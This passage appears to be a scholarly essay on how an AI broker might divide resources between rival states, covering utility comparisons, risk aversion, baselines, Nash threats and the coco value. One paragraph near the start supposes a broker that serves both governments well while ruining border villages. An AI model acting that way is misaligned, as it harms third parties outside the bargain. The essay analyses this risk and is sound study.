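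A government's preferences are the easiest for a broker to learn, because the government takes part in the negotiation. The broker could survey the population instead, but citizens disagree, and merging their answers into one national utility means weighing, for example, farmers' gains against city dwellers'. The broker would then be making within each state the kind of comparison that the Nash solution avoids between states. Future people make no choices, so any utility that a broker assigns to them is a living person's estimate.

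Travis LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI system can perform almost perfectly and transparently and still be misaligned, because it pursues one group's goals at another's expense. A broker could fail this way if it modelled both governments accurately and proposed a deal that suited them but ruined the villages along the border.

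The government decides whether to sign, so using its utility anyway makes practical sense. This is a good reason to use it when working out which deals each side would accept, but a weaker reason to let the government's preferences also determine which acceptable deal is fair.

Population size can also change the split. Suppose B has twice as many people as A, each citizen of A gets *x* from a deal, and each citizen of B gets √(1 − *x*). Adding up everyone's utility doubles B's total, so the utilitarian solution gives A nothing. Equalising the two national totals gives A 0.828 of the resource, and each citizen of B then gains half as much as each citizen of A. Equalising the gain per citizen brings A's share back to 0.618.

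Designers can also take population into account without a common unit of utility by using a weighted Nash solution. If B's gain carries twice the weight of A's, A's share is 0.5. This rule is still scale invariant, but it no longer treats the states symmetrically.

The case for counting people is that people enjoy the water or suffer the war, not the state as such. If a state of 5 million counts the same as a state of 500 million, each citizen of the larger one counts for a hundredth as much. The case for counting states equally rests on the diplomatic convention that states are equals, which gives each of them one vote in the UN General Assembly. A small state would also have little reason to use a broker that favoured its larger neighbour in every dispute. A broker that depends on consent will probably have to count states equally, although more because the small state can refuse than because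 of any argument about fairness.

### Money

The most familiar common unit is money. Rachmilevitch describes the usual model, in which a party's utility is its wealth plus the amount it would pay for its share. Gains are then amounts of money, which anyone can add or compare.

But willingness to pay depends on wealth. Suppose A would pay $1 billion for the whole resource and B, which is richer, would pay $2 billion, with the same curves as before. This is the doubled case in the table, so the utilitarian solution gives B the whole resource. B might need it less than A does but have more to spend. The economist Alfred Marshall used money to measure economic improvement, but Friedman says in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Marshall's measure corresponds only imperfectly to an increase in total utility.

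The result looks better if B can pay A. B could take the resource, worth $2 billion to it, and pay A $1 billion, as much as A would have paid for all of it. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* argues that a model without such payments leaves out options the parties really have, and that the payments reveal a real trade-off between one party's happiness and the other's. But the payments reveal only a rate of exchange for dollars. They do not show that a dollar does as much good in a poor state as in a rich one. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, warned against confusing these questions, since one can measure a party's utility, or move money between parties, without being able to compare their utilities.

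### Each side's best and worst

Range normalisation sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Adding the rescaled utilities gives relative utilitarianism, the rule that Pivato defends for bargaining. Results in the theory of collective choice also support it. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions, mainly by allowing the intensity of preferences to count, and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only method that satisfies the weaker conditions. Karni and Weymark later derived the rule by adding a requirement of impartiality to Harsanyi's axioms.

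Range normalisation assumes that every party has the same amount at stake. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) uses a case from the economist David Pearce to show what can go wrong. A planner chooses between two options for five children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If the scale covers only these two options, the four children each score the first at 1 and the second at 0, while the fifth child does the reverse, so the first option wins by 4 to 1.

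Peitler and Schlag's remedy is to extend the scale to outcomes that are possible but not on offer, including ones in which each of the other children dies. Losing one toy then barely lowers a child's score. The second option scores nearly 5 and the first still scores 4, so the sick child lives. Peitler and Schlag support both versions with proofs. The scale must run over the available options if the planner must ignore preferences about options that are not on offer, and over everything possible if the ranking of two options must not depend on what else is available.

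The wider scale works well here because every child faces the same worst fate, but states face different ones. Suppose B could conceivably lose its capital as well, and this further loss would be as bad for B as losing the whole resource. The present dispute then covers only the top half of B's scale, while it still covers all of A's. Under relative utilitarianism, A's share of the resource rises from 0.75 to 0.94 because B could suffer something worse than losing the resource.

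A broker would therefore need both states to accept the same list of possible outcomes, and it is hard to say how long that list should be. Given the full list of possibilities, Peitler and Schlag derive the relevant set from their axioms. They warn that a planner who could handpick the set could justify nearly any decision.

### Equal variance

Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that setting the best and worst outcomes at 1 and 0 is only one of several symmetrical schemes. One could instead set the worst outcome at 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord address this problem in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They are mainly interested in how a person should weigh rival moral theories, which raises the same mathematical question as weighing rival parties.

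They favour equalising the variance, the average squared distance of a party's utilities from their mean, because they argue that this gives every party an equal say. They formalise this idea in two ways and find that variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions under both, while range normalisation follows under only one. They call their conclusion tentative.

Variance depends on how many options of each kind are on the list, so whoever drafts the list can change the weights without changing either state's preferences. If every division in the running example counts equally, A's utilities have a variance of 1/12 and B's have a variance of 1/18. Equalising the variances multiplies B's utilities by about 1.22, and A's utilitarian share is 0.625. If the list includes only divisions that give A at least half, B's utilities vary more than A's, so the method shrinks B's utilities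 and A's share rises to 0.81.

Designers could reduce this problem by using one scale for all the disputes the broker might handle. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer this approach for another reason. They prove that scaling each decision separately, by range, variance or any similar statistic, can produce cycles. Suppose three states choose between two deals at a time. Scaling makes the gap between the two deals the same size for every state, so the broker recommends the deal that most states prefer. If the first state ranks the deals P, Q, R, the second Q, R, P and the third R, P, Q, the broker will recommend P over Q, Q over R and R over P.

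A single scale removes the cycles and lets one dispute matter more to a state than another. It also requires the designers to estimate how likely each future dispute is. Even with perfect estimates, states with an equal say in the broker's choices may differ greatly in how much they need the benefits.

### Weights taken from the bargain itself

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1967) proposed a different approach in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (published as a chapter in 1969). He considered an outcome acceptable only if some rescaling of the parties' utilities makes it both equitable, meaning that they share the gains evenly, and efficient, meaning that it gives the largest total. That rescaling sets the rate for converting one party's gains into another's.

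In the running example, the rate multiplies B's numbers by 2/√3, or about 1.155. The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions then both give A two-thirds of the resource, as the Nash solution does. As Rachmilevitch notes, John Harsanyi showed in 1959 that every two-party problem has a scale on which these three solutions coincide.

The method provides a unit without requiring anyone to know what the parties think or feel, but the unit does not measure need. Suppose A finds an alternative supply and could get 0.5 without a deal. The Nash solution now gives A 0.833 of the resource, and the factor for B falls from 1.155 to 0.816. One point of benefit to B counts for 29% less than before, although B's wants have not changed. The weights depend on the parties' opportunities, including what each can get without a deal. Citing them as independent evidence that the Nash solution is fair would be circular.

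### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's imagined observer, who has an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place, would compare lives directly. The observer has to judge whether it is better to be a citizen of A or a citizen of B, with that citizen's own tastes in each case. Philosophers call these judgements extended preferences. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that Harsanyi assumed everyone behind the veil of ignorance would have the same extended preferences, which many have disputed. Two observers raised in rival states might well rank national humiliation and poverty differently. A broker in this role would have to rely on its own picture of life in each country.

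The method also settles how population counts. If the observer could be any citizen and B has twice as many citizens as A, the observer has a two-thirds chance of living in B, and the utilitarian solution gives B the whole resource. If the observer could only be one of the two states themselves, the states count equally, but it is unclear what being a state would be like.

Another difficulty is that neither of Harsanyi's two theorems supporting utilitarianism extends well to a setting in which people form their own probabilities, as rival governments do (Mongin and Pivato 2018). Critch and Russell show that when the parties' beliefs differ, a machine maximising a fixed weighted sum can leave a party expecting less than it could under another policy.

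Harsanyi might not have wanted the observer used this way. Vanderschraaf points out that Harsanyi considered comparisons of utility crucial to moral judgements but was much more doubtful that they should directly affect the solution of a bargaining problem.

### Refusing to compare

Every proposed unit brings in a contestable assumption. Using a scale-invariant rule to avoid comparing gains is also a moral choice, so it does not by itself make the broker neutral. Suppose A wants water for golf courses and B wants it for drinking, and their utilities have the same shapes as in the running example. A drought then doubles the importance of every litre to B. B's choices among gambles over the water stay the same, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still give A 0.667 and 0.618 respectively. A broker using a scale-invariant rule cannot take account of B's greater need, even if hospital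 records make it obvious.

Rachmilevitch defends scale invariance as a principle of justice. When utilities represent willingness to pay, it means that a party's share does not depend on how intensely the other side wants the resource, so neither party can take unfair advantage of the other's low willingness to pay. This defence is attractive when intensity reflects wealth or expensive tastes, but much less so when it reflects a need such as thirst. In either case, Rachmilevitch is arguing about what a fair division should ignore, and so accepts that the requirement has moral content.

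Even the Nash solution may involve comparing the parties' gains. INET's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* questions a standard textbook's statement that it involves no such comparisons at all. The rule treats a 1% rise in A's gain as just offsetting a 1% fall in B's. That is a rate of exchange between the parties, even though it does not depend on the units in which each party's gains are measured.

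Some other attractive properties also require comparing the parties' gains. Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, proved that any rule meeting four conditions, one of which concerns sequences of bargaining problems, must equalise the parties' gains on some scale. The theorem does not assume a common unit of utility but implies that the rule uses one, though it leaves open which scale to use. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the result to larger groups in which smaller coalitions can cooperate on their own. They showed that, given some other weak axioms, the only monotonic rules are egalitarian ones, which give cooperating parties equal compensation in compared utilities. A broker for several states could therefore hardly promise that new opportunities will harm nobody without comparing the states'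 gains.

Vanderschraaf simulates how people might learn to divide things. Agents face the same bargaining problem repeatedly and adjust their claims based on experience. They can settle on many conventions, but Vanderschraaf argues that equal shares of the good and equal gains in payoff can come to stand out, and that equal gains tends to prevail when the two differ. He takes this as support for allowing comparisons of utility in problems of fair division.

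This is some evidence that a rule based on comparisons can be stable without an arbitrator. It is weaker evidence about rival states, which may face a dispute like the one over Crimea only once. Equal gains can stand out only to agents who can recognise them, so the model gives a broker no way to find the unit for comparing them. *Convention, correlation and consistency* (2021) reinforces the criticism in Vanderschraaf's later book of the arguments for the Nash solution, but finds potential weaknesses in his case for the egalitarian one.

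The best defence of scale invariance is that rivals could never agree on a comparison. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) compares the problem to translating an unknown language, where several dictionaries may fit everything the speakers say. Several conversion rates between two parties' utilities can likewise fit all the evidence about them. List thinks there are non-arbitrary ways to choose among these rates, but a state that loses by the choice has an incentive to call it arbitrary and to exaggerate its need.

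States could still agree on a cruder measure for a particular dispute, such as litres of drinking water per person, without settling how much utility anyone gets from the water. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend something similar for AI systems in general. They doubt that utility functions capture what people value, and propose that the affected parties negotiate standards suited to each system's role. Such a measure would let the broker respond to the drought, and both sides could check the figures. The states would have to agree on it before they knew which of them it would favour, because doubling B's numbers moves A's utilitarian share from three-quarters to nothing.

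## Why the side that fears breakdown more gets less

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions depend on the shape of B's utility curve but not its scale, so doubling B's utility numbers leaves them unchanged. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both rules, replacing one party with a more risk-averse one gives the other party a better deal. They count one party as more risk-averse than another if it dislikes every gamble the other dislikes, and dislikes it more. The theorem covers deals whose results are certain, such as a division of a resource.

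Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a party that becomes more risk-averse gets a smaller share. Rausser and Simon (2016) give a short proof in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. They measure each party's utility on a scale from 0 for no deal to 1 for its best deal, and the solution gives both parties the same score. A more risk-averse party gets more utility on this scale from every share between nothing and everything. So if B becomes more risk-averse, the old division gives B a higher score than A, and some of the resource has to move from B to A to make the scores equal again.

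### How much B loses

In the running example, B's utility is √(1 − *x*), which is (1 − *x*)ʳ with *r* = 1/2. At *r* = 1, B is indifferent to risk, and smaller values of *r* make it more risk-averse. The Nash solution maximises *x*(1 − *x*)ʳ, which peaks where 1 − *x* = *rx*, so A gets 1/(1 + *r*). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires *x* = (1 − *x*)ʳ. At *r* = 1/4, this gives *x*⁴ + *x* = 1, so *x* is about 0.725.

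| *r* | Sure share worth as much to B as a coin toss for everything | A's Nash share | A's Kalai–Smorodinsky share | A's relative utilitarian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Any |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| 1/4 | 0.063 | 0.800 | 0.725 | 0.843 |

B's share under the Nash solution falls from a half to a fifth, although neither the resource nor A has changed. The theorem does not cover the relative utilitarian solution, but here a risk-averse B loses even more under it.

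*Fear of Ruin* (Foncel and Treich, 2005) explains the Nash result with a measure that Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz introduced in 1977. A party's "fear of ruin" is its utility divided by the rate at which that utility rises as it gets more of the resource. To remove a small probability of losing everything, a party would give up roughly that probability multiplied by its fear of ruin. The Nash solution is the division at which both parties have the same fear of ruin.

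For A this quantity is *x*, and for B it is (1 − *x*)/*r*. At an equal split with *r* = 1/2, A would give up 0.5% of the resource to remove a 1% chance of breakdown, while B would give up 1%. When A has two-thirds of the resource, each state would give up the same amount, about 0.67%.

### Why risk matters to a deal without any

An equal split is no riskier than a split of two-thirds to one-third, so it seems strange that B's attitude to risk should help decide between them. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, question the usual reading of the theorem for this reason. In standard utility theory, one curve describes both how much a party dislikes risk and how quickly additional units lose value to it. If B's curve bends more sharply, B gets more utility from any sure share, and the Nash solution then has to "tax" B, as they put it, for being better off.

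Volij and Winter use a theory by the economist Menahem Yaari that separates the two attitudes. In this theory, a party values sure shares in proportion to their size, and its caution comes from discounting probabilities. Suppose B treats a probability *p* of getting something as if it were *p*². It then values a coin toss for the whole resource the same as a sure quarter of it, as in the running example. The two versions of B make the same choices whenever a gamble offers one share or nothing.

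The Nash solution nevertheless gives the new B half of the resource instead of a third. As long as neither party likes risk, making one of them more risk-averse has no effect. Such parties can't do better with a lottery than with a sure division, and both value sure shares in proportion.

This protection disappears if the talks may collapse. Volij and Winter also consider an alternating-offers game in which each refusal carries a fixed chance of ending the talks and leaving both sides with nothing. B then behaves exactly as if it had the square-root utility, and its caution again reduces its share. If A is indifferent to risk and the chance of collapse after each refusal is small, B gets about a third of the resource. So the risk of collapse alone can make B lose from its caution, even if B values every additional unit as much as A does.

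### When caution helps

Many agreements between states are themselves risky. If B dismantles a defensive line in return for promises that A then breaks, B ends up worse off than if it had never signed. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can be an advantage in such cases, because a more cautious party needs better terms before it will agree.

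Suppose B holds a quarter of the resource now and A holds none. Under any deal, A gets its share for certain, but B has a 20% chance of later losing its whole share. With *r* = 1, B will not sign for less than 31% of the resource, and the Nash solution gives it 66%. With *r* = 1/4, B will not sign for less than 61%, and the Nash solution gives it 80%. A broker therefore has to know whether B fears failing to reach a deal or losing its share after one.

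Risk in a deal can also help the party that bears it. White, in *Prudence in Bargaining*, finds that a risk-averse party typically receives more when its payoff from agreement becomes risky, because the risk makes it bargain more patiently. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* supports this with laboratory experiments in which one party receives a fixed amount and the other receives whatever is left. The party with the uncertain payoff can benefit from its exposure to risk, although less risk-averse parties exploit it better. A state that takes on the uncertain part of a settlement may therefore get a larger share.

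Other exceptions arise from how the parties bargain. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* solves a game in which impatient parties alternate offers, and shows that risk aversion can raise a party's payoff even when everyone is fully informed. Osborne (1985), in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, studies a contest of endurance. Two parties can produce a steady income once they agree how to share it, but each demands more than half. Each can only stand firm or give in, and neither knows how risk-averse the other is.

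More risk-averse parties give in earlier in Osborne's model. If both sides come from the same population, greater risk aversion among some members helps the bolder ones, as the theorem would suggest. But if they come from separate populations, greater risk aversion in one hurts the other. A more risk-averse opponent will keep waiting only if it expects the other side to give in soon, so in equilibrium the other side gives in sooner. Rivals with different institutions and histories look more like two populations than one.

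These models of haggling weaken the claim that the Nash rule reproduces the result of direct talks, but they do not change what a broker would compute under the rule.

### A state that cannot afford to fail

Rausser and Simon find that, under the Nash solution, caution reduces a party's share when it applies to gambles that include breakdown or a deal almost as bad. Caution about gambles among good deals has no consistent effect. For any party, they can construct another that is more averse to every gamble without those bad outcomes and still gets a better deal against every opponent, under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

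One of their utility functions describes an exposed state well. Suppose B gets 95% of its possible benefit from the first 5% of the resource, perhaps because its capital needs that much water to survive, and its benefit rises linearly after that. B is then risk-neutral among deals that give it at least 5%. Against the A of the running example, both rules give B exactly 5%. The B with square-root utility is more averse to gambles among those deals, but the Nash rule gives it almost seven times as much. Rausser and Simon describe the exposed party as one that "desperately wants to achieve an agreement" but hardly cares which one.

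An example in Peters (2021), *Risk aversion for losses and the Nash bargaining solution*, isolates the effect of a worse breakdown. Two parties who value a resource in proportion to their shares divide it equally. If one party's payoff from getting nothing then falls from 0 to −1, while its payoff from any share of a quarter or more stays the same, its Nash share drops from a half to a quarter. Peters also proves that both rules keep the original deal if the parties come to dread everything below it, provided their losses from breakdown grow in the same proportion. B's fear therefore reduces its share only to the extent that A does not feel a matching fear.

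Poverty can have this effect even when the two states have the same temperament. Suppose each state's utility is the square root of its total wealth, and A has reserves worth ten times the disputed resource while B has none. A is then nearly risk-neutral about the resource, and the Nash solution gives it 66%. If B had the same reserves as A, each would get half, so B's poverty reduces its share by about a third.

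The Nash solution gives less to the side that fears breakdown more, which is a serious objection to calling it neutral. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, a study of how households divide work and goods, Sen (1987) accepts that fear of breakdown strongly influences real bargains but finds it odd to call the result just. He writes that telling someone to accept worse terms because failure would hurt them more is "hardly overflowing with anything that can plausibly be called justice". INET also asks why a fair rule should reward the party that minds risk less, and cites Sen's earlier example of workers who accept terrible wages because they might otherwise starve.

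A defender can answer that anyone who accepts Nash's axioms has to accept what follows from them, and INET agrees that the axioms should first be judged on their own merits. But the objection is to an assumption behind the axioms, that only the parties' utilities matter. B might have a square-root utility curve because it soon has all the water it can use, in which case giving more to A is reasonable. The deal would be the same if B had that curve because it has no reserves and dreads going without.

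Even apparent contentment can be misleading. Sen points out that deprived people often learn to want little, which protects them from disappointment, and that people who undervalue their own well-being tend to get a worse deal. If B's government has long expected nothing from its neighbour, it may choose as if a small concession were nearly as good as a large one. A broker that relied on those choices would propose the small one.

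The rule could also encourage B to arm. In Foncel and Treich's model of conflict, two parties divide their resources between weapons and production, and the winner takes what both produce. A party with more fear of ruin always spends more on weapons, and if both become more fearful, total spending on weapons rises. A broker that turned B's fear into concessions would strengthen this incentive, because B could get better terms by arming until breakdown frightened it less. B could also try to get better terms by pretending to be less afraid than it is.

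### The reply from willingness to walk away

The main reply is that a broker that can't enforce its proposals cannot ignore what each state would risk by refusing. Volij and Winter describe a version of the Nash solution, due to Ariel Rubinstein and colleagues, that is stated in terms of this risk. Whenever one party would accept some chance of breakdown to replace the Nash deal with another, the other party would accept the same chance to keep the Nash deal.

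In the running example, B will reject the Nash third and hold out for an equal split only if the chance of breakdown is below about 18%. A will risk breakdown to keep its two-thirds, rather than accept an equal split, as long as the chance is below 25%. B tolerates less risk of breakdown than A, so its demand is not credible. The Zeuthen–Hicks model turns comparisons like this into a series of offers and concessions that ends at the Nash solution. *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) revises that model.

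Fear of breakdown can also help the weaker side. In a model by Rasmusen, bargaining harder makes breakdown more likely, and whoever expects the larger share has more to lose, so they have less reason to bargain hard. This moves the split toward equal shares, though differences in bargaining strength can still make it unequal.

The reply also proves less than it seems to. A gets nothing if there is no deal, so an equal split already gives it a good reason to sign. A would refuse only if it expected more from another route, such as talking to B directly. If direct talks would lead to the Nash division but had a 25% chance of collapse, A's expected utility from them would be 0.5. The broker's equal split would give A the same 0.5 for certain and raise B's expected utility from 0.43 to 0.71. If the chance of collapse were only 10%, the broker would have to offer A at least 60%.

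A broker that makes agreement more reliable can therefore reduce what B loses by fearing breakdown, without leaving A worse off than it would be in direct talks. How much the broker can help B depends on how dangerous those talks would be. A could still refuse in the hope of a better proposal, so the arrangement works best if both states accept the broker's rule before they know what it will recommend.

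Switching to the egalitarian solution, which gives both sides equal gains, would not protect B. In a common unit, escaping a catastrophe counts as an enormous gain, so almost any deal benefits B more than A, and the egalitarian solution offsets this by giving A most of the resource. Under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, making breakdown worse for B while changing nothing else never improves B's deal and usually worsens it. To prevent this, the broker would have to measure gains from a point other than breakdown.

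## Where gains are measured from: threats, the status quo and fair starting points

A baseline is the point from which a bargaining rule measures each state's gain. Theorists usually place it at the disagreement point, but a broker could place it elsewhere. Moving the baseline often changes the deal more than switching to another bargaining rule does.

The effect is clearest when two states divide a fixed total of 1 and each values its share in proportion to its size. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions then coincide, as they do whenever the parties can compensate each other freely. From a baseline of (*a*₀, *b*₀), each state gets its baseline payoff plus half of what is left, so A's share is

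(1 + *a*₀ − *b*₀)/2

All three rules give A 0.6 when the baseline is (0.3, 0.1) and 0.5 when it is zero for both. Only the difference between the two baseline payoffs matters, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the result.

When B's utility is the square root of its share, as in the running example, the rules give different shares, but the choice of baseline still matters more than the choice of rule. Raising A's baseline from 0 to 0.5 raises A's share from 0.667 to 0.833 under the Nash solution, from 0.618 to 0.809 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and from 0.618 to 0.866 under the egalitarian solution. At either baseline, the three solutions give A shares that differ by less than 0.06.

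### Six baselines for one river

Suppose states A and B share a river and could use its whole flow, counted as 1, if they built a dam together. Each values water in proportion to the amount it gets. Without the dam, most of the water runs into the sea. The broker could measure gains from at least six baselines.

| Baseline | What it assumes | Baseline payoffs (A, B) | A's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
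| Today's holdings, frozen | Each state keeps drawing what it draws now | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Status quo projected forward | A finishes a canal it has already started | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Legal entitlement | Both states obey an old treaty | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Equilibrium of non-cooperation | Each state pumps whatever suits it best, given what the other pumps | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Strongest threats | A floods B's valley, and B cannot hit back | 0.20, −0.40 | 0.80 |
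| Equal start | Neither state brings anything to the talks | 0, 0 | 0.50 |

A's share ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 although the river, the preferences and the rule stay the same.

Both sides can check a baseline set at today's holdings, but it favours whoever has taken the most by the day the talks open. If A seizes another 0.1 from B the night before, the baseline becomes (0.4, 0) and A's share rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so A keeps the full 0.1 under the deal. People may overlook this because they tend to prefer an existing arrangement simply because it exists, a tendency William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named "status quo bias" in 1988. One way to test for this bias is to ask whether the broker's designers would still defend the baseline if the two states swapped holdings.

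Measuring gains from the projected status quo, rather than the current one, favours the rising state over the declining one. It also requires a forecast, and B could reasonably object that A started the canal to improve its position in the talks. When power keeps shifting after the signing, the baseline changes too.

The legal baseline accounts for who holds title, which the standard model leaves out. It favours the state that did better in the last treaty, which may have been the stronger one at the time. It can also produce proposals that one state will reject. If A really expects 0.5 once the canal is finished, it will not accept the 0.4 that the treaty baseline gives it.

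The most literal reading of "no deal" is the non-cooperative equilibrium, in which each state does the best it can for itself, given what the other does. Measuring gains from this point favours the state that depends less on the other's help. Between armed rivals, the equilibrium may be a war, in which case the broker has to estimate who would win.

Measuring gains from an equal starting point favours the state with less. That starting point usually differs from what would happen if talks failed, so its defenders have to justify it on moral grounds.

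### Nash's variable threats

Nash's 1950 paper takes the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) lets the parties choose it. Each first declares a threat, meaning what it will do if negotiations fail, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. The parties then apply the Nash solution from that point. Each chooses its threat for its effect on the final deal, so a threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would be foolish.

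Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, work through the case in which the parties can pay each other freely. Let *s* be the largest total the parties can reach, and let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. The first party gets *t*₁ plus half of the remaining surplus, which comes to

*s*/2 + (*t*₁ − *t*₂)/2

The first party therefore wants to make *t*₁ − *t*₂ as large as possible and the second wants to make it as small as possible, so their interests in choosing threats are exactly opposed, even though both want a deal.

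One of Kohlberg and Neyman's numerical examples can be put in terms of a strait. A decides whether to keep the strait open, and B chooses between two shipping schemes. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B chooses scheme 1 | B chooses scheme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the strait open | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| A closes the strait | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the two states act on their own, A keeps the strait open and B chooses scheme 1, which gives A a payoff of 1 and B a payoff of 5. A's payoff minus B's is then −4, but closing the strait would raise the difference to 0. The largest total payoff is 6, so the formula gives each state 3. B pays A 2 to prevent a closure that would have lowered A's payoff by 1 and B's by 5.

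If carrying out a threat would lower the threatener's payoff by *c* and the target's by *h*, compared with what would otherwise happen, the threat raises the threatener's final payoff by (*h* − *c*)/2. A threat therefore benefits the threatener whenever it would hurt the target more than the threatener. In a variant of the example, A loses 1 if it closes the strait while B is using scheme 1. Carrying out the threat now hurts A more, and the result moves to (2.5, 3.5).

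Lloyd Shapley's original method for valuing a party's position does not reflect this change. It starts from what each party can guarantee itself whatever the other does, which is 1 for A and 0 for B in both versions, so the result is (3.5, 2.5) each time. Kohlberg and Neyman prefer the approach based on Nash's threats because it counts the damage a threat does to the party making it.

In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi explains that Nash's cooperative games allow both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Nash's theory needs this strong assumption because A has to be able to bind itself to closing the strait. If it can't, B can refuse to pay, and A will leave the strait open because an open strait is better for A too.

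Repeated dealings make the assumption easier to accept. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend the theory to parties who interact indefinitely and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is then much less of a problem. Related work on reputation suggests one reason, which is that a party can secure almost its full Nash payoff if the other side thinks it might be the type that always demands exactly that payoff and carries out its threat until its demand is met.

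Even so, a broker that built variable threats into its formula would favour A. B might have dismissed A's threat to close the strait as a bluff, but the broker would still give B a worse deal because of it.

### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011) reach the same result in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* by splitting a game into two parts. In their example, two hot-dog vendors can each set up at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share customers equally if they choose the same place. Acting separately, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn $680 in total if the first took the beach and the second the airport.

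The competitive part of the game gives each vendor half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one vendor's gain is the other's loss. The cooperative part gives each vendor half the sum of their payoffs. The "coco value", short for cooperative–competitive, adds the result of optimal play in the competitive part to the best result in the cooperative part. The first vendor's value is $100 + $340 = $440, and the second's is −$100 + $340 = $240. The first vendor therefore works the beach and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport.

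The calculation is fast even for large games, which would suit an AI broker. The result is also less arbitrary than it may look, because all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions with variable threats give the same result when two fully informed parties can pay each other freely (Kalai and Kalai, 2013, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*). But the method requires binding agreements, side payments and parties who value money in proportion to its amount, and rival states often meet none of these conditions.

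Kalai and Kalai also prove that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms. One axiom is that giving a party an extra strategy must never lower its value. They argue that an arbiter would want this property because parties will reveal more of their options if doing so can't hurt them, and the arbiter can then find a larger total payoff. A broker has the same reason to want to learn what each state could do.

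### Paying states for the ability to do harm

Because of the same axiom, the coco value rewards parties for inventing ways to hurt each other, which is its main problem. Suppose A develops a weapon that it does not want to use and that B would pay $1,000 to avoid. By the formula above, A's value rises by $500. A gains this without firing the weapon, and would gain more from a more harmful one. A broker known to use this baseline would give both states a reason to invest in such weapons before every round of talks.

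The axiom goes wrong by treating unavoidable and chosen harms alike. Suppose a fault in A's dam will flood B's valley, and A cannot repair it alone. B would gladly pay A to join in the repair. Now suppose A can hold back the water by itself at no cost. A has only gained an option, so the axiom requires B to pay at least as much as before, even though a flood would now be A's choice.

The game of chicken shows why an extra option should sometimes hurt the player who has it. If two cars are heading for each other and one was built without a steering wheel, the driver of the other should swerve. If both cars have steering wheels, the second driver can reasonably ask the first to swerve half of the time.

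Bargaining with a party that has something to sell differs from paying one that threatens harm, even if the payoffs look alike. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort you, whereas successful bargaining encourages others to trade with you. Paying may therefore lead to losses well above the sum demanded. A single bargaining problem leaves out these further losses because it contains only the present dispute.

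A defender of the coco value can answer that people dislike threats because they already live under norms against making them, and that those norms came from earlier bargains, so a theory that assumes no existing norms should still count threats. This may be right as a theory of how norms begin, but it does not help a broker, because states already have such a norm. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter.

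Alternatively, the broker can accept only fallbacks that the states would carry out. It looks for a correlated equilibrium, which is a plan, possibly using a shared random signal, that neither state would gain by departing from while the other follows it. The states then split the surplus over that plan equally. In the strait example, A always does better by keeping the strait open, so the only such plan gives (1, 5). That is already the largest total, so B pays nothing. If talks failed, both states would still want to follow the fallback, which is not true of a threat made only to extract money.

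This alternative does not always give a single fallback, because many games have more than one correlated equilibrium. In a standoff between two patrol boats, "A gives way" and "B gives way" both qualify, as does tossing a coin between them, and nobody has found a principled way to choose. A small change in A's payoffs can also change which action is best for it, so the fallback can change abruptly. With three or more states, it is unclear whether those outside a coalition should count as one bloc or as separate players. A could also still manufacture a sincere threat, for example by passing a law that removes any government that leaves the strait open without payment.

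A more recent proposal reduces the influence of threats further. In its simplest form, only one state can act and the other can only pay. Suppose A's favourite way of running a dam is worth 4 to A, while the plan with the largest total value is worth 3 to A and 9 to B. B pays A 1, or very slightly more, to adopt the second plan. This leaves A with 4, the same as under its favourite plan, and B with 8. A's ability to flood B has no effect, because flooding would not raise A's best payoff.

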